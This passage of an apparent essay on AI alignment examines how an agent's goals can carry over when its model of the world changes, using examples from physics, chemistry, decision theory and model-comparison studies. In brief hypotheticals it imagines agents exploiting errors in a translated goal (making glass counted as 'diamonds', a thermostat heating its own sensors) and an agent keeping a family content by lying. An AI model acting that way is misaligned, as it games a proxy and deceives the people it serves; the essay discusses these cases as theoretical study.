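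*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), which allowed several captions per picture and several pictures per caption, reached a more favourable conclusion. It reported that vision and language models share distinctions fine enough to match human judgements. The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026), which tested relations between concepts. In many language models, subtracting "man" from the representation of "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts and tried 15,455 analogies of this kind. The right answer was among the ten closest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% for every vision model.

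They proved that a linear map can match all the concepts of one network with those of another only if every such relation in the first also holds in the second. Exact linear translation from text to pictures therefore fails. They expect the gap to remain as networks grow, because pictures and text contain different information. This seems right for many of their analogies, which involve countries and capitals. A photograph of a street in Paris may contain very little about being a capital, so a goal about capitals might have no counterpart in a network trained only on photographs.

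A successor will usually learn from similar data to its predecessor, so comparisons between language models are more relevant to most cases of goal transport. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared four language models feature by feature. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A single dictionary for all four models explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Matching separate dictionaries after training works less well, and even two dictionaries for the same model can differ if their training starts from different random values.

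*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar dictionary, built from four language models and then applied to a fifth. When two models read the same text, their 32 most active features overlapped by about 0.6, or roughly 24 shared features. Pairs that included the fifth model overlapped just as much. This is encouraging for attaching a goal to a feature and moving that goal to another model.

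However, Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary to find common features, so their result shows that a shared vocabulary is possible, but not that each model would arrive at it independently. None of these experiments tested mediation or redundancy. Given their results, a new language model is likely to have counterparts for many ordinary concepts, but these counterparts are much less likely to have exactly the same boundaries.

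### Small errors under optimisation

Small differences at the boundaries may not matter for a system that only describes the world, but they can matter a great deal for one that acts on a goal. Suppose that an old and a new version of a yes-or-no concept differ in one case in a thousand. The entropy of the old version given the new one is then at most

−0.001 · log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 · log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

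This is about a tenth of the bound in the coin example, so by the standards of the theorem the translation is excellent.

Now suppose that the concept is "diamond" and the exceptions are pieces of an unusual glass, which the new version counts as diamond. An agent that picks up stones at random will be wrong about one in a thousand. But if a diamond costs $1,000 to make and a piece of this glass costs $1, an agent with a million dollars can make either a thousand diamonds or a million pieces of glass. If its goal is to have as many "diamonds" as possible, it will make the glass, and the translation will be wrong about everything the agent makes, even though it was wrong in only 0.1% of the cases that its designers measured.

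The danger grows with the number of plans an agent considers. If one plan in a thousand exploits an error in the translation, and such plans score higher than any other plan, an agent that compares ten plans will choose a bad one about 1% of the time. With a thousand plans this rises to 63%, and with ten thousand it is almost certain. A more capable agent can therefore do worse with the same translation. The agent has no particular reason to seek out the exceptions if they are as hard to produce as real diamonds and score no higher, but entropy doesn't measure difficulty or score.

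We would like a limit on the largest error. If the new utility of every state the agent could bring about is within δ of the correct value, then choosing the best state by the new function loses at most 2δ. A limit on the average error can't guarantee this, because the agent's own choices determine which cases come up.

Tests on ordinary data can also miss differences between representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed so far and still differ in what they predict would happen if somebody intervened. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a network that correctly draws a symmetrical skull but produces the two sides through separate pathways, without a single concept of symmetry. Researchers could see this by changing the network's weights, but not from the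 picture alone.

Even an exact natural latent has this weakness, because the theorem covers only the cases that the shared predictions allow for. For example, adding a second thermometer in the opposite corner of a room doesn't stop a thermostat from warming its own sensors. If it warms both thermometers, they will still agree, and the latent will have the thermostat's target value while the room stays cold.

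## Assigning value when one old concept becomes several

A new model may contain several counterparts of an old concept, which isn't always a problem. Pärnpuu gives the example of pain, which can correspond to different brain activity in different people. An agent that wants to relieve pain should relieve it in all of them, so its goal just covers a longer list of conditions. The problem is harder when the agent has to choose between counterparts, because an action can produce more of one without producing more of another. As with the two definitions of temperature, past use of the old concept may not show which one to pursue.

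### Newton's mass

Suppose designers who know only Newton's physics give an agent the goal of increasing the mass of a 1 kg metal ball. The agent then learns special relativity, which offers two quantities it could increase. The ball's rest mass, m, is the same however fast the ball moves. Its relativistic mass, M, grows with its speed v:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so M is 1.25 kg.

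Bringing the ball to that speed therefore adds 0.25 kg if "mass" means relativistic mass and nothing if it means rest mass. It also takes at least 2.25 × 10¹⁶ joules, roughly the energy of a five-megaton bomb. An agent that values rest mass would consider this an enormous waste and would glue 0.25 kg of lead to the ball instead.

Past use of the word doesn't help, because nobody in Newton's time could have noticed the difference. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, and at that speed the two quantities differ by only five parts in a billion.

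The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that Newton's word "mass" referred only partly to each of the two quantities, because neither fits everything Newtonians believed about mass.

| Newtonian belief | True of rest mass? | True of relativistic mass? |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | No | Yes |
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its motion | Yes | No |
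| A collision doesn't change the total mass | No | Yes |

As an example for the last row, two 1 kg lumps of clay, each moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, collide head-on and stick together. Their rest masses add up to 2 kg before the collision, but the combined lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kg. The total relativistic mass is 2.5 kg before and after. Relativistic mass does better in two rows of the table and rest mass in one, but that count means little because a different list of beliefs could reverse it.

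Rivadulla (2004) disputed Field's conclusion in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, arguing that "mass" has always referred to the same thing, because relativity needs only one mass, the one that doesn't depend on motion. Energy and momentum grow with speed, and on this view physicists who spoke of a growing mass were misdescribing that growth. Einstein recommended speaking only of rest mass in a 1948 letter. Rivadulla also cites John Earman, who replied to Field in 1977 that there was strong evidence for identifying Newton's mass with rest mass.

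Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, gives a general reason why a word can keep its referent when the theory around it changes. Suppose we count coins by weighing them together, and each coin weighs about 5 grams. If the total is 49 or 51 grams, we conclude that there are ten coins, because there can't be 9.8 or 10.2. Similarly, a word can keep its referent despite a good deal of error in the theory describing it if the possible referents are sparse, like whole numbers. If they are dense, like fractions, a small change in the theory can move the word to a different referent.

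Rivadulla makes a good case about how physicists should use the word "mass", but it is less helpful for interpreting a goal, because that depends on what somebody wanted the mass for. If the designers wanted as much metal as possible, rest mass is the obvious choice. But they may have wanted a ball that is hard to push. According to formulas in Rivadulla's paper, a ball moving at 0.6 of the speed of light needs 1.25 times the usual force to accelerate it sideways and about 1.95 times to accelerate it forwards. The second figure matches neither kind of mass, so there is at least one more candidate for what the designers wanted.

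In his AXRP interview, Armstrong suggested that old concepts in physics tend to have a single clear successor, but added that this might be because physicists discarded the others. Relativistic mass seems to be a successor they are now discarding.

### When imprecision starts to matter

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, explains why such ambiguities can go unnoticed for so long. Some assumptions about a scientific term clearly belong to its definition, while others only might. For example, people assumed that a straight line was the shortest path between two points and that it obeyed Euclid's geometry. They never had to decide whether the second assumption belonged to the definition, because they thought the same lines satisfied both.

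This kind of imprecision is harmless as long as exactly one thing satisfies the core assumptions and it also satisfies the doubtful ones. A discovery can show that nothing satisfies all the assumptions, or that several things satisfy the core ones. Relativity implied that the shortest paths in physical space aren't quite Euclidean, so nothing satisfied both assumptions about straight lines. Two quantities satisfied the core assumptions about mass. Papineau's other example of several things fitting one concept is "gene", since modern biology has found several kinds of stretches of DNA that fit the original idea.

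Papineau thought there is usually no objective reason to repair a definition one way rather than another. Scientists once thought of both electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat, as fluids that flow between bodies. They were wrong about both, but they kept the word "electricity" and dropped "caloric". Papineau suspected that the choice depended on whether the scientists wanted to be seen as continuing a tradition or breaking with it.

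This didn't trouble Papineau, who saw it as "simply a matter of deciding how to use words". But if an agent's utility function contains the word, its definition determines whether the agent pursues the lead or the energy of a bomb. Pärnpuu considered cases like mass the hardest kind of ontology identification, because the agent would have to understand the theories behind the concepts. That understanding is surely necessary, but it isn't enough, since physicists understand both theories well and the goal still has two readings.

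Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes judging whether a term refers by looking only at the conditions in which its theory is accurate. This suggests that an agent could sensibly limit its old goal to cases where everything moves at everyday speeds, since there it can ignore the ambiguity. But one reading of the goal gives the agent a strong reason to leave those conditions.

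### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer has a similar problem when it learns about neutrons. Its old model contained one kind of carbon atom, but the new one contains several. Carbon-12 has six neutrons, carbon-13 has seven and carbon-14 has eight. They all form the same chemical bonds, so a diamond can contain any of them, and the agent has to decide which ones count toward its goal.

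Suppose an agent's utility function counts a carbon atom as diamond when its four neighbours are also carbon, and the agent then learns from nuclear physics that carbon has several isotopes. If it now counts only carbon-12 as carbon, it would value a typical diamond about 5% less than before, because about 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13 and the probability that all five atoms are carbon-12 is 0.989⁵ ≈ 0.946. If it counts every atom with six protons, the diamond keeps its full value, but the agent may also make diamonds from carbon-14.

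Some of this is a question of fact. Half of any sample of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so an agent that wants its diamonds to last should avoid carbon-14, however it defines carbon. But physics doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond, while it lasts, counts toward the agent's goal.

Yudkowsky compared this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something we should care about a lot. We normally apply the word "person" to whole human minds. Once we know that minds have parts, we have to decide what to think of a creature that has only some of them. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex than we do. They can work out how to reach a goal and they show empathy, but they don't have recursive language, which lets us put one phrase inside another. Yudkowsky pointed out that even if these facts were settled, we would still have to decide how much to care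 about chimpanzees.

Suppose we define a person by these three abilities and treat each as either present or absent, which gives eight combinations. We already agree that a typical adult, who has all three, is a person and that a stone, which has none, is not. The other six combinations are undecided, so 2⁶ = 64 definitions fit both judgments. If we also require that gaining an ability never stops someone from being a person, 18 definitions remain. Thirteen of these include chimpanzees and five exclude them, but that majority doesn't settle whether chimpanzees are persons.

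Anyone who rewrites "person" in terms of these abilities has to choose one of the 18, and in doing so decides whether chimpanzees count as persons. Yudkowsky meant this when he said that redefining the terms of a utility function decides a question of value. A programmer might make that decision by accident, for example by requiring all three abilities to keep the definition tidy, which would exclude newborn babies as well.

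It may be possible to separate the technical part of the problem from the part about values. Yudkowsky suggested asking first how an agent could attach "carbon" to carbon-12 if there were no other isotopes, and then how it could recognise borderline cases and ask its programmers about them. Even the first step is difficult, so solving it would be progress. He also pointed out that an agent that thinks of its programmers as things made of classical atoms may not know where to find them in a world of quantum fields. Finding them is probably the easier problem, because programmers are sparse, in Norton's terms, and little else nearby could be mistaken for one.

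The number of borderline cases depends partly on luck. Armstrong noted in the AXRP interview that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a clear gap between humans and other animals, and that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the boundary is unclear. The concept would be more complicated if many Neanderthals were still alive. One option he considered was not creating beings that would blur the boundary. An agent with a goal about persons might create them anyway, particularly if they took fewer resources to make happy.

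### The decision theory of growing awareness

Economists and philosophers call it "growing awareness" when someone discovers a possibility they had never considered. The best-known theory of it is in Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013).

In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules possibilities out. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and we learn that C is false, we divide the other two by 0.8 to get 0.75 and 0.25. The odds between A and B are 3 to 1 before and after. Reverse Bayesianism runs this backwards. An agent that has only considered A and B, with odds of 3 to 1, discovers C and gives it a probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.8 is divided in the old proportion, so the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In general, as *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes the rule,

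π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

for all old events E and F, where π₀ gives their probabilities before the discovery and π₁ gives them afterwards. The rule doesn't determine how much probability C should get.

It often seems reasonable to leave the odds between familiar possibilities unchanged when a new one appears. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies this rule to someone who draws objects one at a time and sometimes finds a new kind. For example, a naturalist who catches an unknown species of beetle usually has no reason to change the odds between two familiar species.

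Karni and Vierø also make an assumption about value, which they call invariant risk preferences. It requires an agent to rank lotteries (gambles with known odds) the same way whatever acts it is considering. So if the agent preferred one gamble to another before the discovery, and both have only old outcomes, it will still prefer that gamble afterward. This amounts to goal persistence for the old outcomes, but it doesn't determine the value of the new one.

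Suppose an agent can take 0.7 for certain or a gamble that is worth 1 if A is true and 0 if B is true. At first, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.75, so the agent takes it. Then it discovers C, in which the gamble leads to an outcome it had never imagined, with utility u. The gamble is now worth

0.6 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 + 0.2 · u = 0.6 + 0.2u,

which is more than 0.7 only if u is greater than 0.5. The theory provides the 0.6 and, once the agent has chosen a probability for C, the 0.2. But u has to come from the preferences the agent has after it becomes aware of the outcome. An economist can measure those preferences by watching what the agent chooses. This doesn't help an agent that is still trying to work out what its old goal implies about the new outcome.

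Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended the theory to agents that expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and gave those unknown outcomes a utility as well. This can explain why some people avoid the unknown and others seek it out. But that utility applies to discoveries the agent can't yet describe, so an agent that discovers carbon-14 still needs a value for it.

### Do the old odds survive?

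Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson criticised reverse Bayesianism in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see them going into your best friend's house. You suspect an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely compared with the two of them just being friends. But you had already considered both of those possibilities, so reverse Bayesianism requires the odds between them to stay the same.

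A defender could reply that this depends on what counts as the old possibility. Suppose the odds of an affair against friendship were 3 to 1, and you now give the party a probability of two thirds. The rule gives the affair a probability of 0.25 and friendship without a party about 0.083, so the ratio is still 3 to 1. But friendship with or without a party has a probability of 0.75, so the odds against an affair are now 3 to 1. The rule holds if "friendship" means the innocent explanations you had already thought of, but fails if it means friendship in general. To apply the rule, you first have to translate the old event into the new model, and the rule doesn't include a method for doing that.

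Steele and Stefánsson also described cases in which the new idea is a distinction rather than an extra possibility. Suppose you wonder whether the foreign film at a local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that the difficulty of the language also matters. You know that the owner has simple tastes, so you expect easy language, and because you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely. *Unforeseen Evidence* treats such changes as growing awareness, which preserves the old odds, followed by ordinary learning, which may change them. This seems a fair description of the film example, where the new distinction made you use something you already knew about the owner. But it also makes the original rule much less informative, because the odds someone ends up with can still differ from the old ones.

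A similar objection applies to invariant risk preferences. Suppose somebody prefers taking a medicine tested on chimpanzees to waiting another year for one that isn't. They learn more about chimpanzee minds, decide that chimpanzees are persons and change their preference, even though both outcomes were in the original set. The person could describe the outcomes more finely, as harming a person or harming an animal, so that no preference about a single outcome has changed. But then the old preference doesn't determine the new one, and we still have to work out how the old outcome maps onto the new ones.

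*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises the further concern that, when several parties are involved, one may point out a new possibility because it benefits them, so we shouldn't automatically give it weight. An agent that asks people about borderline cases could have the reverse problem, since whoever chooses the cases can influence the answer.

### Keeping several readings

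Armstrong would have the agent produce several translations before it commits to any of them. He calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind a goal break down, and he calls extending them into the new model "concept extrapolation." In the 2022 interview, he described early experiments with image classifiers.

One of these used pictures of faces. In the training data, every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and every other face had the word "sad". A system trained on these pictures could have learned to recognise expressions, words or both. The system then encountered smiling faces with "sad" written on them and other faces with "happy". Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a benchmark that tests whether a system detects that the two features no longer match and produces a separate candidate for each.

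A simpler version used handwritten digits. Each training picture showed one digit above another, either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could use hundreds, since any curve in any digit would also predict the label. Armstrong's main insight from this work was that unlabelled pictures can show which features are worth considering. From many pictures with a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, the system can learn that whole digits vary separately. It would need to consider half-digits if it were given pictures in which half a digit had changed.

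The unlabelled pictures show where the readings differ, but not which one the designers meant. Each of the two kinds of mixed picture could be a "zero" or a "one", which gives four possible rules. The label could match the top digit, match the bottom digit, be "one" only when both digits are ones, or be "one" when at least one of them is. Two further labels, one for each kind of mixed picture, would identify the intended rule, just as one labelled stone would separate the real diamond from the counterfeit.

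Armstrong's group next wanted to apply the method to CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level, and agents typically learn to run to the right. If the coin is moved, these agents run straight past it. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), Armstrong and colleagues reported that an agent using concept extrapolation could handle the moved coin without any new information about rewards. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, a 2025 paper on the same method, describes a system trained to learn several concepts that agree on the training data but disagree on some new cases. In all of these tests, researchers could check the results against a known right answer, which nobody has for the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person.

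An agent with several candidate concepts can look for an action that is good under all of them. Gluing lead to the metal ball increases both kinds of mass, and a diamond made only of carbon-12 counts as diamond under either reading of "carbon". When no such action exists, Armstrong suggested combining the candidates so that each has diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms.

Suppose an agent has $100 and can write the word "happy" on a picture for $1 or make a real person smile for $10. If it maximises words + smiles, it will write 100 words and make nobody smile. If it maximises log(words) + log(smiles), it will spend $50 on each and produce 50 words and five smiles. This is much better if the designers wanted smiles, but the agent could have produced ten by asking them first and spending all its money on smiles.

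The result also depends on which candidates are on the list. Armstrong called this kind of combination a placeholder and accepted that it works badly when candidates are directly opposed. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined someone who wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Armstrong would ignore such a candidate unless the person's behaviour supported it. He also believed, but hadn't proved, that an agent with a good model of the world could rule out the most perverse readings, such as filling the universe with videos of happy people, and that real human happiness would then be among the strongest candidates left.

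Asking people avoids some of these problems, but the answer depends on whom the agent asks, and when. One of Armstrong's favourite examples of a successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Most of the men who signed the Declaration of Independence in 1776 would presumably have denied that the phrase implied women should vote.

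## Deciding what to value when the old concept has no counterpart

Asking people which counterpart of a concept they meant helps only if the concept has one. Sometimes the new ontology has no counterpart for it, as when physicists gave up the ether. An agent whose goal depends on such a concept has four main options.

Suppose a family that believes in ghosts builds an agent to make sure the ghosts in its house are content. The agent lights candles, tends the family graves and takes silence in the attic as a sign that the ghosts are content. Then it adopts a better model, in which there are no ghosts and the noises in the attic come from the water pipes.

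| Choice | What the agent now values | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the value to whatever played the old concept's role | The pipes, which made the noises | Calls a plumber |
| Value what went along with the old concept | Candles and well-kept graves | Carries on much as before |
| Count the world as worthless | Nothing | Has no reason to prefer any action |
| Care only about worlds where the concept applies | Ghosts, in case they exist after all | Spends everything on that small chance |

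The first choice sounds sensible in general but silly here, because "role" is ambiguous. The family believed that ghosts made the noises and that the ghosts were its dead relatives. The pipes play the first role, and nothing plays the second, except perhaps the family's memories. As Papineau pointed out, nothing seems to settle which assumptions define a term, but the agent has to choose some before it can decide what to do.

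The second choice has a similar problem, because many things went along with contented ghosts. One was the family's belief that the ghosts were content, which the agent could maintain by lying.

### Writing off the actual world

The third and fourth choices usually lead to the same behaviour, although they look very different. If the agent gives every world without ghosts the same utility, those worlds can't affect its choice, however likely they are, as happened with AIXI-atomic. So an agent that counts the ghostless world as worthless is indifferent between all its actions only if it gives ghosts a probability of exactly zero. If it gives them a probability of one in a million, it may sell the family's furniture to pay for a séance that would make a ghost happier if one existed.

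The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a real example of the fourth choice in *Against the normative realist's wager*. Some philosophers think that things matter only if there are facts about value that we can't reduce to facts about the natural world. Some of them doubt that such facts exist, but act as if they do, because they think nothing they did would matter otherwise. Carlsmith imagined an angel called Martha, who knows whether these facts exist and offers you a deal. If they exist, Martha will pay you $100. If they don't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive.

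If you give the special facts a probability of 1% and are certain that nothing matters without them, the 99% chance of the fire has no effect on the deal's value. The deal is worth 0.01 × $100 = $1, so you should accept it. But Carlsmith would refuse, and so would almost everyone else.

Carlsmith objects that it is overconfident to be certain that nothing matters without the special facts, and that an absence of facts about what matters is different from a fact that we should be indifferent. If there are no such facts, nothing requires us to stop caring about the children, and we probably won't. The same distinction applies to utility functions. U being undefined for a state is different from U being zero there, so whoever fills the gap with zero is making a decision that the old goal didn't make.

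Carlsmith also suggested a way to measure how strongly someone holds such a view. Martha now offers two buttons. The red one saves one life if the special facts exist, and the blue one saves N lives if they don't. Suppose someone assigns 10% probability to the special facts existing, 1% to things mattering without them, and 89% to nothing mattering. This person should be indifferent between the buttons when N is 10, since 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 × 10. If N is 9, they should prefer a 10% chance of saving one life to a 90% chance of saving nine.

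We could test the ghost agent the same way, by offering it one button that pleases a ghost if ghosts exist and another that tends N graves if they don't. If the agent chooses the first button no matter how large N is, none of its old value has transferred to the graves.

### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky defended a version of the first choice in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. The title echoes "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for what we have observed. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system still had to explain why it appears to rise. Yudkowsky proposed that, by default, new theories about what things are made of should also leave our values unchanged.

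In his main example, people value warmth for its own sake and want the world around them to be warm whether or not they feel it. Physicists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people are horrified, because there is apparently no heat in the universe, only particles bumping into each other. Others conclude that heat exists and consists of moving particles, so warm baths were warm all along.

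The horrified reaction combines two claims. Physics has shown the first, that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe. The second, that heat is only worth having if it is a basic ingredient, is a value judgement and doesn't follow from the first. Yudkowsky's rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y replaces X in the utility function unless there is some reason against it. For heat, temperature serves as the translation map, so someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter will still prefer it.

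Picturing fast particles doesn't give anyone a warm feeling. Yudkowsky's explanation was that our emotions respond to the picture of the world we are born with, in which warmth is a simple quality, and don't automatically respond to physics. He recommended imagining warmth whenever we imagine disordered motion. We don't need to do this for socks, because we can see that a sock is threads woven together.

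Heat does have a counterpart in the new physics, so this case is easier than that of the ghosts. But it shows that people can talk themselves into thinking a concept has no counterpart by insisting that the counterpart be as simple as the concept seemed. An agent should therefore check that the old concept really has no counterpart before choosing among the four options.

The rule is harder to apply if people had valued the warmth of chili peppers and the warmth of a fire as the same thing. Peppers contain a chemical that sets off some of the same nerves as heat, but they are no hotter than their surroundings. By default, both kinds of warmth would inherit the old value. But people might change how they feel about peppers when they learn the difference, and then it isn't obvious which physical things should inherit the value. Yudkowsky called this a more complicated rescue and didn't say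 how to carry it out. An agent with $100 to spend on warmth would need an answer to choose between firewood and chili powder.

### Two consistent agents

Yudkowsky described three types of agent that might face the discovery that heat is the disordered motion of particles. A 1-agent is confused because it has feelings about warmth and doesn't know whether they should apply to moving particles. A 2-agent has erased those feelings. A 3-agent has attached them to disordered motion.

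Suppose a 2-agent and a 3-agent each have ten hours to spend on playing music or tending a fire. Both value an hour of music at 2. The 3-agent values an hour of tending the fire at 3, and the 2-agent values it at 0.

| | Value of the day if it stays as it is | Value, by its present standards, if it becomes the other type |
|---|---|---|
| 2-agent | 20, from ten hours of music | 0, from ten hours of fire |
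| 3-agent | 30, from ten hours of fire | 20, from ten hours of music |

Each agent refuses to become the other, for the same reason Omohundro's book lover refuses to become a book burner. Both agents are consistent, so a 1-agent that wants only to be consistent has no reason to prefer either.

Yudkowsky's argument for becoming a 3-agent appeals to the 1-agent's intuitions, which are confused, but by which it doesn't seem sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This wouldn't persuade a 2-agent, but he pointed out that arguments for discarding warmth wouldn't persuade a 3-agent either, and that the 1-agent hasn't yet committed to the foundations of either.

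People who become convinced that they ought to be 2-agents still have their old feelings and can change their minds. Yudkowsky thought it was perhaps lucky that humans can't rewrite their own code. An AI system that rewrote its code to fit such a conviction would lose the intuitions it needed to reconsider. Such a system would therefore be safer if it kept its old goal, and its uncertainty about that goal, until someone had checked the decision.

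In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the example of somebody who no longer thinks that "soul" is a meaningful concept but still claims to value people's souls. Ngo considered this irrational. If such people don't mind being irrational, we can try to show them that they will lose by their own standards, for example by accepting a series of bets that costs them money whatever happens.

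This works against agents whose choices conflict with each other, but the 2-agent and the 3-agent have no such conflict, and neither does an agent that cares only about worlds with souls. That agent may lose all its money in worlds without souls, but it doesn't count that as a loss. Ngo also mentioned an agent that pretends to have its old ontology and acts on its old values, and excluded this as an unreasonable translation. To exclude it, we need standards of what is reasonable, and Ngo accepted that those standards can change as ontologies improve.

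### Going back to before the mistake

The rescue rule can preserve a mistake along with a value. Suppose someone who likes warmth comes to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric, and then concludes that this fluid is what makes warm things good. When scientists abandon caloric, the person could look for the nearest thing to it. That might be electricity, which people also thought of as a fluid, but a charged battery doesn't provide the warmth the person liked in the first place.

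Yudkowsky's alternative was to "rewind and rescue", which means going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and attaching it to the new physics. He recommended the same for people who believe that things are good because God commands them and then stop believing in God. In another Arbital example, similar but on a smaller scale, someone asks for orange juice and there is none in the fridge. Lemonade is a good substitute if they are thirsty, but not if they were about to bake an orange cake.

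This only works if there is an earlier feeling to return to. Yudkowsky imagined aliens born with instincts to obey a Hive Queen and to believe she knows everything. If they find out that she doesn't, they have no such feeling. They could decide to obey queens who merely know a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. The second option would create the missing counterpart, which would be impossible for caloric.

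An AI given the goal of maximising caloric would be in the same position as the aliens. Its designers wanted warmth before they had the theory of caloric, but the AI has only the theory. To rewind, it would have to ask them what they wanted the caloric for, or work it out from other evidence.

It is also unclear how far back to go. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice believes that property should change hands only by consent. She then wonders whether anyone can own atoms, since her body constantly exchanges them with the air. Her theory didn't depend on a mistake about atoms, so she can keep it and say that people own changing collections of them.

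Other moral theories have more awkward histories. Christian theology helped turn people against slavery, and many came to believe in equal rights partly because they thought God had created all souls equal. An atheist who discarded every moral theory that depended historically on that belief might lose equal rights as well. But people are bad at building moral theories, and keeping all of them could preserve a lot of nonsense. Yudkowsky described several consistent rules for deciding which theories to keep, but did not choose between them.

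### Dephlogisticated air

People can keep a goal after giving up the concept they used to state it, as happened in chemistry. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn because they contain a substance called phlogiston, which they release into the air. On this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can hold no more phlogiston. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley heated a compound of mercury and obtained a gas in which things burned remarkably well. He came to believe that this gas, which we now call oxygen, was air without phlogiston, and he called it "dephlogisticated air".

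In *The Discovery of Oxygen*, a passage from his 1776 book on gases, Priestley described being repeatedly surprised by the gas. He mixed some with another gas that would have made common air unfit for breathing or burning, and left it overnight. The next day, a candle burned even better in the mixture than in common air. Priestley still told a friend he was satisfied that the original gas was common air, but wanted a mouse to complete the proof. He expected a mouse to live for about a quarter of an hour in that amount of common air, but the mouse he put in the gas lived for a full hour.

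Suppose Priestley had told an agent to produce ten litres of dephlogisticated air, meaning air with its phlogiston removed, and the agent then learned modern chemistry. Phlogiston does not exist, so no gas fits that description. If the agent goes by the description, its goal has no counterpart in modern chemistry.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's theory of reference explains why the agent could make oxygen instead. In *Genes* (1982), he argued that different uses of the same word can refer to different things. Every use goes back to an "initiating event". In some of these events, a person names a thing they are in causal contact with, and in others, they intend to refer to whatever fits a description. We identify the event behind a particular use by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said what they did.

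*Genes* applies the theory mainly to the history of genetics, but Kitcher also used Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" as a case study. When Priestley said that a mouse could live for an hour in dephlogisticated air, we can best explain his words by his contact with the gas in the jar, so he was talking about oxygen. If he said that removing all the phlogiston from common air would produce dephlogisticated air, he was relying on the description, and his phrase referred to nothing. The gas in the jar stayed the same while its description changed from common air to dephlogisticated air and then to oxygen.

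Kitcher contrasted two attitudes a scientist might have toward a description. One scientist wants to refer to a natural kind, hopes that the description fits it, and will abandon the description if it doesn't. Another wants to refer to whatever fits the description, and will keep the description even if no natural kind fits it. Kitcher thought that either attitude could be reasonable, depending on the scientist's purpose. If Priestley had the first attitude, the agent should make oxygen, but if he had the second, the agent can't achieve the goal.

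The instruction alone doesn't show which attitude Priestley had, but his notes on the candle and the mouse would be good evidence. As a precaution, an agent could store the samples and experiments behind its terms along with their definitions, which should let it carry over more of its goals.

Samples are also ambiguous, because everything belongs to many kinds at once. Kitcher noted that when someone points at an animal and calls it a tiger, the animal is also a mammal and a carnivore. He answered that the speaker's other dispositions determine which kind is meant, since the speaker wouldn't call every mammal a tiger. Priestley's dispositions might not have been precise enough for this. Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, also makes a candle burn more brightly, but a mouse can't survive in it. Either gas might do if Priestley wanted it for lamps, but only oxygen would do for breathing. An agent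 could ask what he would have said about such cases, but there may be no definite answer if he had never considered them.

Even a goal about phlogiston might partly survive. Ladyman (2011) argued in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* that the phlogiston theory correctly described some of the world's causal structure. For example, burning and breathing both make the air in a closed room less able to support a flame. Priestley would have said they add phlogiston, and we would say they use up oxygen. A goal of keeping phlogiston out of the air in a mine can therefore become a goal of keeping that air rich in oxygen, although no substance in modern chemistry corresponds to phlogiston. A goal of collecting a kilogram of phlogiston has no comparable translation.

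### Do real values always survive?

The choice of translation would matter less if every reasonable translation led to similar values. In *Science-informed normativity*, Ngo gave one example in which a better ontology brings people's values closer together and one in which it moves them further apart.

The first example compares an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, with a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. The philosopher Derek Parfit convinces both that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian's values hardly change, but the egoist now has a reason to care about people who are partly the same person as the egoist, and so moves closer to the utilitarian's values.

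In the second example, two people who refuse to coerce others come to see their own minds as collections of parts with different aims. One keeps forcing themselves to do things. The other decides that one part of a mind shouldn't coerce the rest, and gives their sense of duty less power.

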